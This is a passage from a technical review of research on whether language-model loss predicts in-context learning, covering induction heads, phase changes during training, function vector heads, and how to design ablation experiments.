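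The same data also allow a comparison of training corpora at nearly equal loss. One Mamba model was trained on a version of the Pile, a mixture of web text, books, code and papers, and another on C4, a collection of web pages. On FineWeb-Edu, which neither had trained on, their losses were 3.32 and 3.31. The Pile model did better on exam questions (4.51 against 5.04), and the C4 model did better on questions about everyday physics (3.73 against 4.14). Their averages over five tasks were close, at 4.70 and 4.75, and don't show either difference.

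Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same training data and similar loss will do about equally well on downstream tasks. But their prompts contain a question and no examples, and most of the answers depend on knowledge from training, so their data can't show whether this includes learning from examples.

### Equal loss with different results

Two models with the same architecture, data and loss can still differ in what they have learnt. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Most of their models were transformers that fill in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one. On text generated by a random grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. A normally trained model reached 3.204, and another, trained with an extra objective meant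 to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206.

Liu and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal vectors to identify part of a sentence's grammatical structure. Its accuracy was 89.9% with the normal model and 83.1% with the other. Larger models also outperformed smaller ones with almost the same loss, and some models kept improving on the later tasks after their loss had stopped falling. They attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and prove that ordinary training moves towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss.

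It is not obvious that this applies to in-context learning. A classifier has access to a model's internal vectors, which can differ even if the predictions are the same, whereas few-shot accuracy depends only on the predictions. Two models that give the same probabilities in every text must also answer every few-shot prompt identically. So when two models are both close to the minimum loss, their few-shot results can differ much only on prompts that are rare in the training text or absent from it, as many few-shot prompts are. Liu and colleagues point to a finding by Xie and colleagues that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with similar perplexity. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so equal perplexity means equal loss.)

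Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning directly. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on different parts of a Korean corpus for 72,000 steps each, and measured each model's loss on the same 70,000 texts from seven sources. The table below covers three tasks, which are classifying film reviews as positive or negative, sorting news headlines into seven topics, and answering questions about a passage. For the first two, it gives the score without examples and then with 70 examples.

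| Training text | Loss (nats) | Film reviews, accuracy | Headlines, F1 score | Passage questions, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 5.03 | 75.3 → 83.5 | 49.3 → 60.7 | 50.7 |
| Online forums and news | 5.04 | 66.9 → 54.2 | 47.3 → 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Five public datasets, about half news | 5.42 | 72.5 → 69.9 | 35.3 → 43.3 | 30.2 |
| News | 5.46 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 48.0 → 14.4 | 0.1 |

The first two models have almost the same loss and sort headlines about equally well without examples. With 70 examples, the blog model improves by 11 points, while the other drops to 8.2, the score a model would get by always choosing the most frequent topic. The second model can evidently sort headlines, but the examples prevent it from doing so. The pair in the last two rows differs in the same way.

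Shin and colleagues advise against comparing the loss of a model trained on one source with that of a model trained on several, because the latter has seen more of the sources in the validation set. This weakens the comparison in the first pair but not the second, since they treat the five public datasets as a single source.

The losses also match only approximately, and a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in few-shot scores. Blog models trained on 27 and 54 billion tokens of distinct text have losses of 5.11 and 5.05 and answer 10.9% and 49.1% of the passage questions, a difference of about 6 points per 0.01 nats. At that rate, the 0.012-nat difference between the first pair in the table would account for about 7 of the 42 points between them. The second pair's 0.038-nat difference could account for most of its 30-point gap on the passage questions, but is unlikely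 to explain why examples hurt performance on headlines.

Saphra's worry applies here too, because Shin and colleagues stopped these models after the same number of steps. The forum-and-news model might have learnt to use examples if training had continued.

Another pair of models is harder to explain as a difference in progress. A model trained on 28.7 billion tokens from a question-and-answer site and an encyclopedia had practically the same loss as the blog model trained on 27 billion (both about 5.1). The question-and-answer and encyclopedia model answered 42.1% of the passage questions, against 10.9% for the blog model, but classified only 59.2% of the film reviews correctly, against 80.3%. Each model is ahead on one task, so neither is simply at an earlier stage than the other. Few-shot accuracy on one task may also be a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

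When Shin and colleagues followed a single model through training, its few-shot scores rose as its loss fell. Someone who looked only at that run would conclude that loss predicts few-shot learning well.

### The few tokens that need recall

Architecture can matter a great deal for particular tokens and still leave the average loss almost unchanged. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models, some with attention and some without, on the Pile. They singled out tokens that complete a pair already seen in the text, such as the second "Rice" in an article that mentions Tim Rice twice. They left out pairs that occur more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised those. What remained was 6.4% of all tokens, and these are much the same tokens that an induction head could copy. Losses for three models with about 360 million parameters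 were as follows:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with attention | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV, a recurrent model | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena, a convolutional model | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

The transformer and RWKV differ by only 0.03 nats in overall loss. On recall tokens they differ by 0.65 nats, which means the transformer typically gives the right token a probability of 50% and RWKV gives it 26%. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted recall tokens less well than an attention model with 70 million.

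Arora and colleagues explain the difference by how the models combine information from different positions. With attention, the text itself determines which earlier positions matter. The other models use filters fixed during training, and these models need to be wider to handle longer texts. To test this explanation, the researchers added attention to a simple convolutional model, only at repeated pairs and in fewer than 10% of its layers. The resulting model had a lower loss than the transformer. This is more convincing than the table because the change targets the recall tokens and leaves most of the model unchanged.

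Earlier tests on artificial data did not reveal the problem because the model had to recall only one item per text, always at the same position and from a small vocabulary. The convolutional models did this perfectly, but real text requires many recalls over varying distances. Riechers and colleagues' experiment with "Mr. Wonka" and "Mr. Dursley" has the same limitation. A recurrent network almost matched a transformer in that experiment, but there was only one name to remember.

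Mayilvahanan and colleagues found Llama and Mamba much more alike, perhaps because their test questions hardly require recall. Mamba also adjusts what it keeps and discards based on the text it is processing, so it may have less trouble with recall than RWKV and Hyena had in 2023.

### Changing the order of the documents

Developers usually fill a model's context window with unrelated documents. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Pretraining*, put similar documents next to each other instead. They found the nearest neighbours of each of 235 million web documents and linked the documents into a path that visits each one once. The reordered models had the same architecture as the standard ones and were trained on the same 306 billion tokens, so they differed only in the order of the documents.

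The reordering seems to have improved the use of context in particular. Average accuracy over seven classification tasks with 32 examples rose from 70.1% to 74.9%. (These are averages of the seven scores listed in the paper, which itself reports averages of 66.0% and 71.3%, also a gain of about 5 points.) The reordered model did no better than the standard one at answering two sets of factual questions from memory. Both scored 17.0% on one set, and the reordered model scored 48.0% against 49.3% on the other. When the researchers added relevant passages to the prompt, the reordered model was ahead by 3.7 and 3.5 points, respectively.

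Shi and colleagues' models trained on reordered documents also had a lower loss on Wikipedia, scientific papers and books, even though the researchers arranged these test documents in random order. Some of the 5-point improvement in in-context learning may be associated with this lower loss, so the result doesn't establish that reordering improved in-context learning independently of loss.

The training losses can't be used for matching either, because a document is easier to predict when the context window already contains another one on the same subject.

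A cleaner test would compare the finished standard model with an earlier checkpoint of the reordered model that has the same loss on new documents in random order. If the checkpoint still learnt more from examples than the standard model, and this held at other matched losses, the order of the documents would have an effect that loss does not capture.

### In-context learning that fades

A model can get worse at in-context learning while its loss falls. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight images show the same character as the ninth, so the model can find a match and copy its label. Every character also keeps the same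 label throughout training, so the model can instead memorise the labels and ignore the context.

Singh and colleagues used two tests to find out which it was doing. In the first, they labelled two characters 0 and 1 at random, so the model could find the answer only in the context, and guessing would be right half the time. In the second, none of the eight images matched the ninth, so the model had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the first test rose and later declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased. The training loss kept falling as the model switched from using the context to using memory. The researchers ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy on the first test peaked.

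This shows that in-context learning does not always improve as loss falls. Reaching a loss threshold also may not secure the ability permanently, since the model gained in-context learning and later lost it at a lower loss. Plotting accuracy against loss would reveal the later decline, but comparing two checkpoints at the same loss might not.

The fading makes sense because both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so the model can lower its loss without keeping the one that uses context. The fading was slower when there were more characters to memorise, and when a few characters were common and most were rare, as words are in natural language. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the fading.

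Ordinary text contains so many rare names and one-off facts that a language model can seldom predict it from memory alone, which is a reason to expect in-context learning to fade less in real pretraining. Singh and colleagues found the same fading when they replaced the images with word vectors from LLaMA, but the task was still artificial, with fixed labels.

### Opposite movements and loss thresholds within a run

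In real language models, parts of in-context learning sometimes get worse between checkpoints. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, distinguish two abilities. Task recognition means identifying the task from the examples and then solving it with knowledge from pretraining. They measure it by giving each example a random label from the right set, such as "positive" or "negative". Task learning means learning the link between inputs and labels from the examples themselves. They measure it by replacing the labels with unrelated symbols, so the model can't rely on the labels' meanings.

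Wang and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints of each model on 16 classification datasets. They counted how often one ability rose by more than 1 percentage point between neighbouring checkpoints while the other fell by more than 1 point. In some models this happened in more than half of the pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They interpret this as competition between the two abilities. In-context learning with correct labels, which draws on both abilities, also fluctuated, and in Pythia-2.8B it continued to do so during the later stages of training.

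If both abilities rose and fell at random, they would move in opposite directions about half the time, so observing a share near one half is weak evidence that they compete. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the changes that pass the 1-point cutoff may be noise. Even if the abilities don't compete, the result counts somewhat against the idea that loss determines in-context learning, because two abilities that improved steadily as the loss fell would rarely move in opposite directions unless the measurements were very noisy. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint with different items and examples would show how much of the movement is noise.

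Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, studied a toy task that makes it easier to see when different abilities develop. Each training sequence interleaves several series of points. Every series follows its own rule, a rotation in five dimensions, and has its own pair of labels, which change from one sequence to the next. When a label marks the return of an earlier series, the model must use the label to predict the first new point, and then continue the series.

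The model learnt the second skill much earlier than the first. Its error fell early in training on points after the first, while its error on the first point stayed high and then dropped abruptly. The drop began after about 15 million training examples when the context contained one series, and after about 25 million when it contained five.

This is a problem for any single loss threshold. After 20 million examples, the model has one average loss, but it has begun to recall from a context with one series and not from a context with five. Each version of the task might still have its own threshold, but knowing one would not reveal the others. Du and colleagues' four tasks, which shared a threshold of about 2.2, may therefore be a special case.

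Daniels and colleagues also found that the two skills rely on different mechanisms. When they replaced the final label with that of another series in the context, the trained model got the first point wrong but predicted the later points about as well as before. It had evidently identified the series from the first point without using the label. They found a similar gap in OLMo checkpoints on translation from examples, where the model became good at the second token of the answer before the first. Few-shot accuracy that counts only complete answers would miss the earlier improvement.

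### When is the average loss enough?

Arora and colleagues' division of tokens helps explain why loss predicts in-context learning so well in some studies and so badly in others. Let w be the share of recall tokens, R the average loss on them and O the average loss on all other tokens. Then

average loss = w × R + (1 − w) × O

If two models have the same average loss, a difference in R must be offset by an opposite difference in O that is w ÷ (1 − w) times as large. With w = 0.064, a model that is 0.65 nats worse on recall tokens needs to be only 0.044 nats better on the others. The average loss therefore barely limits how well or badly a model can recall.

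When models of different sizes share an architecture and a corpus, R and O presumably fall along nearly the same path, so a given average always comes with about the same R. That would explain Du and colleagues' single curve. Removing attention changes how hard recall is compared with everything else. Another corpus may contain less repetition, or fewer passages that resemble a list of examples, so learning to use them lowers the loss less. Training for very long on data that the model can memorise may also take it off the path, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

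This makes induction heads hard to test. Models on the same path tend to have the same loss, the same few-shot accuracy and equally developed induction heads, so comparing them can't show which of these depends on which. Models on different paths differ at the same loss, but usually in many ways besides their induction heads.

The period in which the heads form may help separate in-context learning from loss. Model size seems to make little difference to when the heads form, but a large model's loss falls faster. There should therefore be a range of losses that a small model reaches after its heads have formed and a large model reaches before. Du and colleagues could not have seen this, because their first checkpoint, after about 43 billion tokens, probably came too late. If small models have the larger token-loss difference in that range, and large models catch up once their own heads form,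 the heads would predict a difference between models that loss does not. Models at the same loss would also have had different amounts of training, so the researcher would need to check that other abilities do not show the same reversal.

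## Does appearing at the same time show that induction heads cause in-context learning?

No, although it makes some connection between the two very likely. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and most of the gain from context appear in the same short stretch of training, and that this happens repeatedly across models with more than one layer. But a third change could produce both, and timing alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the heads.

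### What happens in the phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than one layer, they report four changes between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens:

- The token-loss difference jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. Before this window the loss hardly fell beyond the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it kept falling.
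- Induction heads formed, as measured by the prefix-matching score.
- The training loss fell faster for a while, which left a visible bump in the loss curve.
- The losses on individual tokens began to change in a different direction.

Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

The researchers located the window by how fast the token-loss difference was changing, so the difference rises there by construction. The evidence comes from the other three changes, which fall in the same window.

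The bump is easy to explain if context suddenly becomes more useful. These models process up to 8,192 tokens at once, so more than 99% of positions come after the 50th. If context lowers the loss at a typical position after the 50th by another 0.25 nats, the average loss falls by nearly as much. Most new skills, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to noticeably change the average.

The researchers picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded its loss at every checkpoint, which gave a list of 10,000 losses per checkpoint. They used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists vary most, and plotted each training run as a path in those two dimensions. The path turned sharply during the window, except in the one-layer model.

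They also compared the model's losses on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the window. Most of the changes involved repetition. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This example is better evidence about the mechanism than the timing is. General improvement doesn't explain why "Mrs Potter" would become harder to predict, whereas a model that has begun to copy earlier patterns would make this mistake. But it is only one passage, and it doesn't show how much of the rise in the token-loss difference comes from copying.

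Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window when induction heads appear, but they call it naive to attribute all of that to induction heads.

### Why a shared jump is better evidence than a shared trend

A jump happens at an identifiable point in training, unlike a steady rise, so two unrelated jumps would coincide only by chance. For the small models, Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints over 10 billion tokens, one every 50 million. If a second, unrelated jump were equally likely at any point in the run, it would have about a 2% chance of falling within 100 million tokens of the first. The real chance is higher because most things in a model change early in training, but coincidence is still a poor explanation when the jumps match in many models.

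A common cause is much harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues suggest one possibility, that the phase change may be when a model learns to use the output of one layer in another. Induction heads need this ability, but other mechanisms that use context may need it too. If they all appear together, the heads will form when the token-loss difference jumps, even if they cause only a tenth of the jump.

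The one-layer model can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it can neither form induction heads nor combine layers. The smeared-key model, an altered transformer that can form induction heads in a single layer, is therefore a better test. The problem is worse in large models, where more heads make more other combinations possible. Olsson and colleagues consider these other combinations the most compelling alternative to their explanation.

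### How much do the study's limits matter?

The large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, and most of these are twice as far into training as the one before. Near the phase change, they fall at roughly 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. If the heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the token-loss difference jumped at 4.2 billion, the data would look the same as if both had happened together. If two unrelated jumps were equally likely to fall in any of the 14 intervals between checkpoints, they would fall in the same one about 7% of the time. The sparse checkpoints are a serious weakness because the claim is most in doubt for large models. The small models have enough checkpoints to avoid this problem.

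Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. The changes coincide across models of different sizes and designs, so the lack of repeated runs casts less doubt on the coincidence itself than on what it means. Without several seeds of the same model, nobody can check whether the token-loss difference also jumps late in runs where the heads form late.

All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same texts in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could have taught all of them several ways of using context at once. This explanation is unlikely, because the researchers trained some of the small models again on a dataset of only books and the phase change developed in the same way. But because the models share their data and most of their settings, they don't provide 34 independent cases of induction heads and in-context learning appearing together.

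A less obvious problem is that the learning-rate warm-up may have influenced when the phase change came. According to the study's technical details, the small models went through the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion. The main text nevertheless rules out a scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay as the trigger. The warm-up can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same warm-up and no phase change.

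Finally, even if induction heads produced the whole jump, they might not produce most of the gain from context at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could take over while the token-loss difference stays at 0.4 nats.

### What sets the date?

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider tried to predict when the heads form, in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (B, the number of texts per update of the weights) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per text). As the date they took the point at which the highest induction score in the model starts to climb. The number of training tokens before that point was roughly

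N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens. When the batch size is doubled, the induction heads appear after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates, because each update uses twice as much text.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at 0.986. Some of this correlation is built in, because the number of tokens equals the number of updates times the batch size times the context size, and the prediction also includes both sizes. Better evidence for the formula is that the heads formed after fewer updates every time the researchers increased the batch size or the context size.

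The formula helps explain why so many of Olsson and colleagues' models changed together. They all had a context size of 8,192 tokens and, at least early on, used about a million tokens per update, so the formula gives nearly the same date for all of them, about 0.4 billion tokens. That is well before the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues report for the small models. The formula may be less accurate here because Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained only with shorter contexts, and it dates only the start of the climb. A slow warm-up may also have delayed the induction heads.

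The order of events within a run is hard to establish. In one model examined in detail, accuracy on repeated random tokens rises slightly later than the induction score, as one would expect if the heads produced the copying. But accuracy counts only the cases in which the right token is the model's top prediction. The average rank of the right token improves at about the same time as the induction score, so the apparent delay comes partly from the choice of measure.

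Models that form induction heads earlier do not always reach a lower final loss. With the context size fixed at 1,024, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose again, although the heads formed no later. All of these models trained on a billion tokens, so a larger batch also meant fewer updates, which probably explains the higher loss. This result doesn't count against induction heads as a cause of in-context learning, because the researchers measured the final loss on chunks of only 64 tokens to put all models on an equal footing, and this leaves out most of the gain from a long context. But it shows that batch size affects both when the heads form and the loss, so it confounds any comparison of models trained with different batch sizes.

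### Abilities that arrive at random times

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider repeated six combinations of batch and context size with three seeds each, and for each combination the induction heads formed at about the same time across seeds. The timing of specific abilities seems to vary far more between seeds. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One of their prompts was the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8. They counted the ability as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model's top prediction was 9.

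The models that learnt to solve the prompt did so at points scattered over the training run. Some of the smaller models never learnt it, while all twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learnt it earlier on average. In the runs shown in detail, the probability of the right token jumps between two neighbouring checkpoints, just as several heads acquire recognisable attention patterns. One head attends to the previous token and another to the token it should copy.

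The researchers then tested whether the model had failed earlier because it lacked these patterns. They recorded each head's attention pattern at the first successful checkpoint and imposed it on the same head at the previous checkpoint. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects reproduced most of the jump in probability. The rest of the model could evidently already solve the prompt when given the right attention patterns.

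That is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed the attention patterns without changing the weights. But they selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably makes the recovery look better than it would on a new one. Most of the analysis also uses one prompt per task, although Baherwani and colleagues say the findings hold with several. Completing one row of digits is also a much narrower measure of a model's in-context learning than its token-loss difference.

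Induction heads form at a predictable point in training, while this simple kind of copying appears at unpredictable times. One possible reason is that the heads compete with everything else that affects the prediction. A small difference in their strength can decide whether 9 ranks first or second, and shift the recorded date of copying by thousands of steps. The induction score, which measures attention on random tokens, would not show this effect. Another possibility is that the smallest Pythia models form induction heads less reliably. Measuring both dates in the same runs would help decide between these explanations.

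If many abilities arrive abruptly but at different times, their combined effect on the loss can still look smooth. Baherwani and colleagues see their results as support for this view of the loss curve. If they are right, the phase change is unusual mainly because it affects so many tokens at once.

### How different dates make a sharper test

For sudden changes, seed swapping works only if the runs differ in timing. This variation in timing can also provide evidence against induction heads as the cause. Suppose the heads form after 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 billion tokens in three seeds (invented figures). If the difference jumps at those same three points, the evidence for a link is much stronger than any single run could provide. If it jumps at 1.4 billion tokens in every seed, the heads probably don't trigger it. If the jump is over before the heads begin to form in one seed, the heads did not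 cause it in that seed.

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could both appear early in a seed simply because that seed learns everything faster. Timing a third event in training helps to detect this. One candidate is the early peak in the influence of word frequency that Michaelov and colleagues found, since reaching it presumably requires no copying. If the heads and the jump both come early in a seed but the frequency peak comes at the usual time, faster learning in general does not explain their timing.

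We can't use a third date to detect causes that appear at the same time as the heads, such as the model learning early to combine layers. Separating those causes from the heads requires an intervention, no matter how many seeds we train.

In the GPT-2-style models, induction heads form at nearly the same point in training across random seeds, so comparing seeds provides little variation. Changing the batch or context size shifts that point much more, but it also changes the rest of training. Changing how often word pairs repeat in the training text doesn't clearly shift it. In Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider's experiments, more repetition made induction heads stronger but didn't make them form earlier.

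### More than one jump

Induction heads can't explain in-context learning when the answer isn't in the prompt, so a model may need further changes to learn in context in those cases. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a toy problem made up of three tasks, each of which labels the same items differently. The model sees four labeled examples, which reveal the task, and must then label an item that isn't among them, so it can't find that item in the prompt and copy its label.

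A small transformer with two attention layers learnt this in three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The new item only, so it has to guess between the three tasks |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belongs to |
| 3 | 100% | Complete pairs of items and labels |

In the second stage, the model finds the answer by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks, an item might be "red" in one task and "blue" in the other. If the examples show "blue" for a different item, the answer must be "red", because no two items share a label within a task. With eight items and four examples, this happens in 4 out of 7 cases, which should raise accuracy from 50% to 79%. Accuracy therefore jumps before the model has learnt how items and labels go together.

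In the third stage, the first layer attaches each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does for an induction head, and the second layer uses these pairs to infer the task. One early head could therefore support both copying and a mechanism that does not copy, which is an example of the common cause that worried Olsson and colleagues. A study that measured only induction scores and accuracy might attribute the effects of both mechanisms to induction heads.

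With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but Minegishi and colleagues still found abrupt changes in the attention patterns. Different heads specialised in different things at the same time, and their effects blended. A smooth rise in few-shot accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism that forms suddenly, but it does mean that timing can't identify the mechanism.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

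Real language models also seem to acquire more than one mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and function vector scores at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared and continued to rise gradually for the rest of training.

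Few-shot learning starts to improve when induction heads appear, which would suggest that they cause it. The long improvement afterwards would suggest function vector heads instead, since their scores also kept growing, but this second match is only a shared trend because almost everything in the model improves over that period.

Many of the strongest function vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores were high early in training and fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that went the other way, and they consider two explanations:

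- Induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. The model learns the simpler mechanism first and replaces it in some heads once the better one develops. This doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had a high induction score.
- These heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores fall because their attention is now divided between several jobs. If function vector heads needed induction to work, however, those with low induction scores should matter little, and ablation suggests that they matter a great deal.

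Yin and Steinhardt seem to favour the first explanation, but call both conjectures.

Part of the delay between induction heads and function vector heads may come from how they are scored. A head can get a high induction score even if the model knows nothing about the world, but no head can raise the probability of "Cairo" by much if the checkpoint has not yet learnt Egypt's capital. The gradual rise in function vector scores could therefore partly reflect the model's growing knowledge. Using only questions that each checkpoint can already answer in some other form to date the heads' appearance would reduce this problem.

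How Yin and Steinhardt chose heads also affects their finding that heads switch from induction to the function vector mechanism but not the reverse. They ranked heads mainly by their scores at the end of training and then looked back at earlier checkpoints. A head that had made this switch would be counted as a function vector head, so the remaining induction heads are largely those that never changed. Some heads do switch, but observing this at eight checkpoints can't show that the earlier induction stage was necessary. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

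### A warning from human reading times

A study of human reading shows how misleading a coincidence in time can be. People tend to read a word more slowly if it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers therefore test how much a language model's word probabilities help predict reading times. This fit improves early in training, peaks and then often gets worse, even though the model's loss continues to fall.

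Oh and Schuler found that the fit to human reading data peaked at about 2 billion training tokens in Pythia models of every size. But all Pythia models use the same batch size and form induction heads at around that point, so the peak could depend on either the amount of text or the phase change. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox separated the two by training GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. This moved the phase change, and the peak moved with it, which the amount of text alone can't explain. The phase change came at points in training that spanned three orders of magnitude across the models, and the peak coincided closely with it in three of the four sets of reading data.

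Aoyama and Wilcox tested whether the new induction heads make the models less humanlike by switching off one head at a time. They found no consistent relationship between a head's induction score and how much the model's fit to reading data improved without that head. In Pythia-70M after 2 billion tokens, the two had a correlation of 0.7 across the model's 48 heads on one set of reading data. Across other models, checkpoints and reading data, more than half of the combinations showed no significant correlation, and the sign tended to differ between Pythia and GPT-2 models.

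None of the paper's 200 correlations survived correction for multiple tests, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.7. By the usual formula, a correlation that large across 48 independent heads would easily pass. The change of sign between model families is a better reason for doubt, because a head that copies earlier patterns should not hurt the fit in one family and help it in another.

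Aoyama and Wilcox point to a similar result for grammar. In BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns matching the grammatical structure of sentences emerge suddenly, and that scores on a grammar test jump soon afterwards. Yet across 25 seeds, models with stronger patterns did not score significantly better on the test.

In their last experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox penalised two-layer GPT-2 models during training for forming particular attention patterns. The penalty on copying kept induction scores near zero, but its effect on the final fit to human reading was mixed. With one set of reading data, the fit was worse than in the ordinary model at both penalty strengths. A penalty on grammatical attention patterns helped more consistently, though the fit still declined somewhat in many cases. They suspect that the penalties suppressed only part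 of the phase change, and that the models still acquired other abilities that reduce the fit, such as memorising rare words.

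## What does switching off attention heads show?

Switching off attention heads, or ablation, shows which ones a trained model relies on. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference seems to come from induction heads. In larger models, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads. Switching off induction heads that aren't also function vector heads lowers accuracy little more than switching off randomly chosen heads.

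In an ablation, the researcher runs one checkpoint twice on the same texts, once intact and once with an attention head switched off. The training time, training data and all other weights are the same in both runs, so a shared trend over training can't produce the difference between them.

Ablation has its own confound, however. Many heads are useful, and removing one may make the model worse at many things at once. If few-shot accuracy drops from 60% to 45%, the head may have helped the model use the examples, but it may also have helped it read the question or spell the answer.

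### Three ways to switch off a head

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which can do more damage than the loss of the head's information would. Suppose one number in the output always lies between 1.9 and 2.1. Only the variation within that range carries information about the text, but later layers have also adapted to a value of about 2. Setting the number to zero gives those layers a value far outside the range they received in training.

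Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, here 2.0, so it removes only the variation. Yin and Steinhardt chose it for this reason, although their findings held when they used zeros or the output of another, randomly chosen head. The average still contains whatever the texts have in common. If they are all few-shot prompts, it may still indicate that the text is a list of questions and answers.

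Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "zero ablation" and "mean ablation". *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) applies both to a head's attention scores, the numbers from which the model computes the attention weights. Its zero ablation sets the scores to minus infinity. Its mean ablation sets them to their mean, which presumably makes the head attend evenly to everything. Such a head can no longer find earlier matches, but it still passes on a blend of the context.

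Removing a head also disturbs later heads, which may now attend to the wrong positions. Olsson and colleagues prevent this with a pattern-preserving ablation:

1. Run the intact model and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use their recorded patterns.

Later heads attend to the same positions as before, and only the information they read there can change. The method therefore misses anything a head contributes by changing where other heads attend. A previous-token head could look almost useless, because the induction head that depends on it keeps its recorded attention pattern.

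### Separating a specific effect from general damage

Most studies compare switching off the chosen heads with switching off an equal number of random heads. This is a fairly weak test because many heads score low on both induction and function vectors, so a set that does more damage than a random one may just be more useful than average. The comparison also depends on how the random heads are chosen. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* takes them from outside the top 300 by induction score, which keeps induction heads out of the control group but may also fill it with heads that contribute little to any task.

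A head's layer can also affect how much damage its removal does, since later layers build on its output. To control for this, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* removes the 2% of heads in each layer that copy most strongly and compares the result with removing the same number of random heads from each layer. But this method selects heads even from layers without real induction heads, such as the first.

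Yin and Steinhardt instead drew random heads from one chosen layer at a time. This works only for small ablations. Llama 2, their largest model, has 1,024 heads, with 32 in each layer. Removing 20% of them means removing roughly 200 heads, and at most 32 of those can come from the chosen layer.

A stricter comparison would use control heads whose removal raises the loss by the same amount. As with a partial correlation, it is better to match on the loss at an early position than on the average loss. Suppose that removing either the induction heads or the control heads raises the loss at position 5 by 0.1 nats, but few-shot accuracy falls by 15 points without the induction heads and by 4 without the control heads. General damage is then a poor explanation for the difference.

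The researcher can also give the model a control task that needs no context, such as factual questions without examples. The figures below are invented:

| | Few-shot accuracy | Accuracy on the control task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 50% |
| Induction heads removed | 45% | 48% |
| Same number of other heads removed | 40% | 32% |

The induction heads matter more for in-context learning than the other heads do, once the general damage from removing heads is subtracted. Removing the induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy by 15 points and accuracy on the control task by 2, a difference of 13 points. Removing the other heads lowers few-shot accuracy by 20 points, but it also lowers control accuracy by 18, a difference of only 2 points. Proportions lead to the same conclusion. Removing the induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy by a quarter and control accuracy by 4%, while removing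 the other heads lowers both by about a third.

The intact model must score well above chance on the control task. Otherwise, switching off a head can hardly lower its accuracy there, and every head will seem to matter specifically for in-context learning.

### Olsson and colleagues' small models

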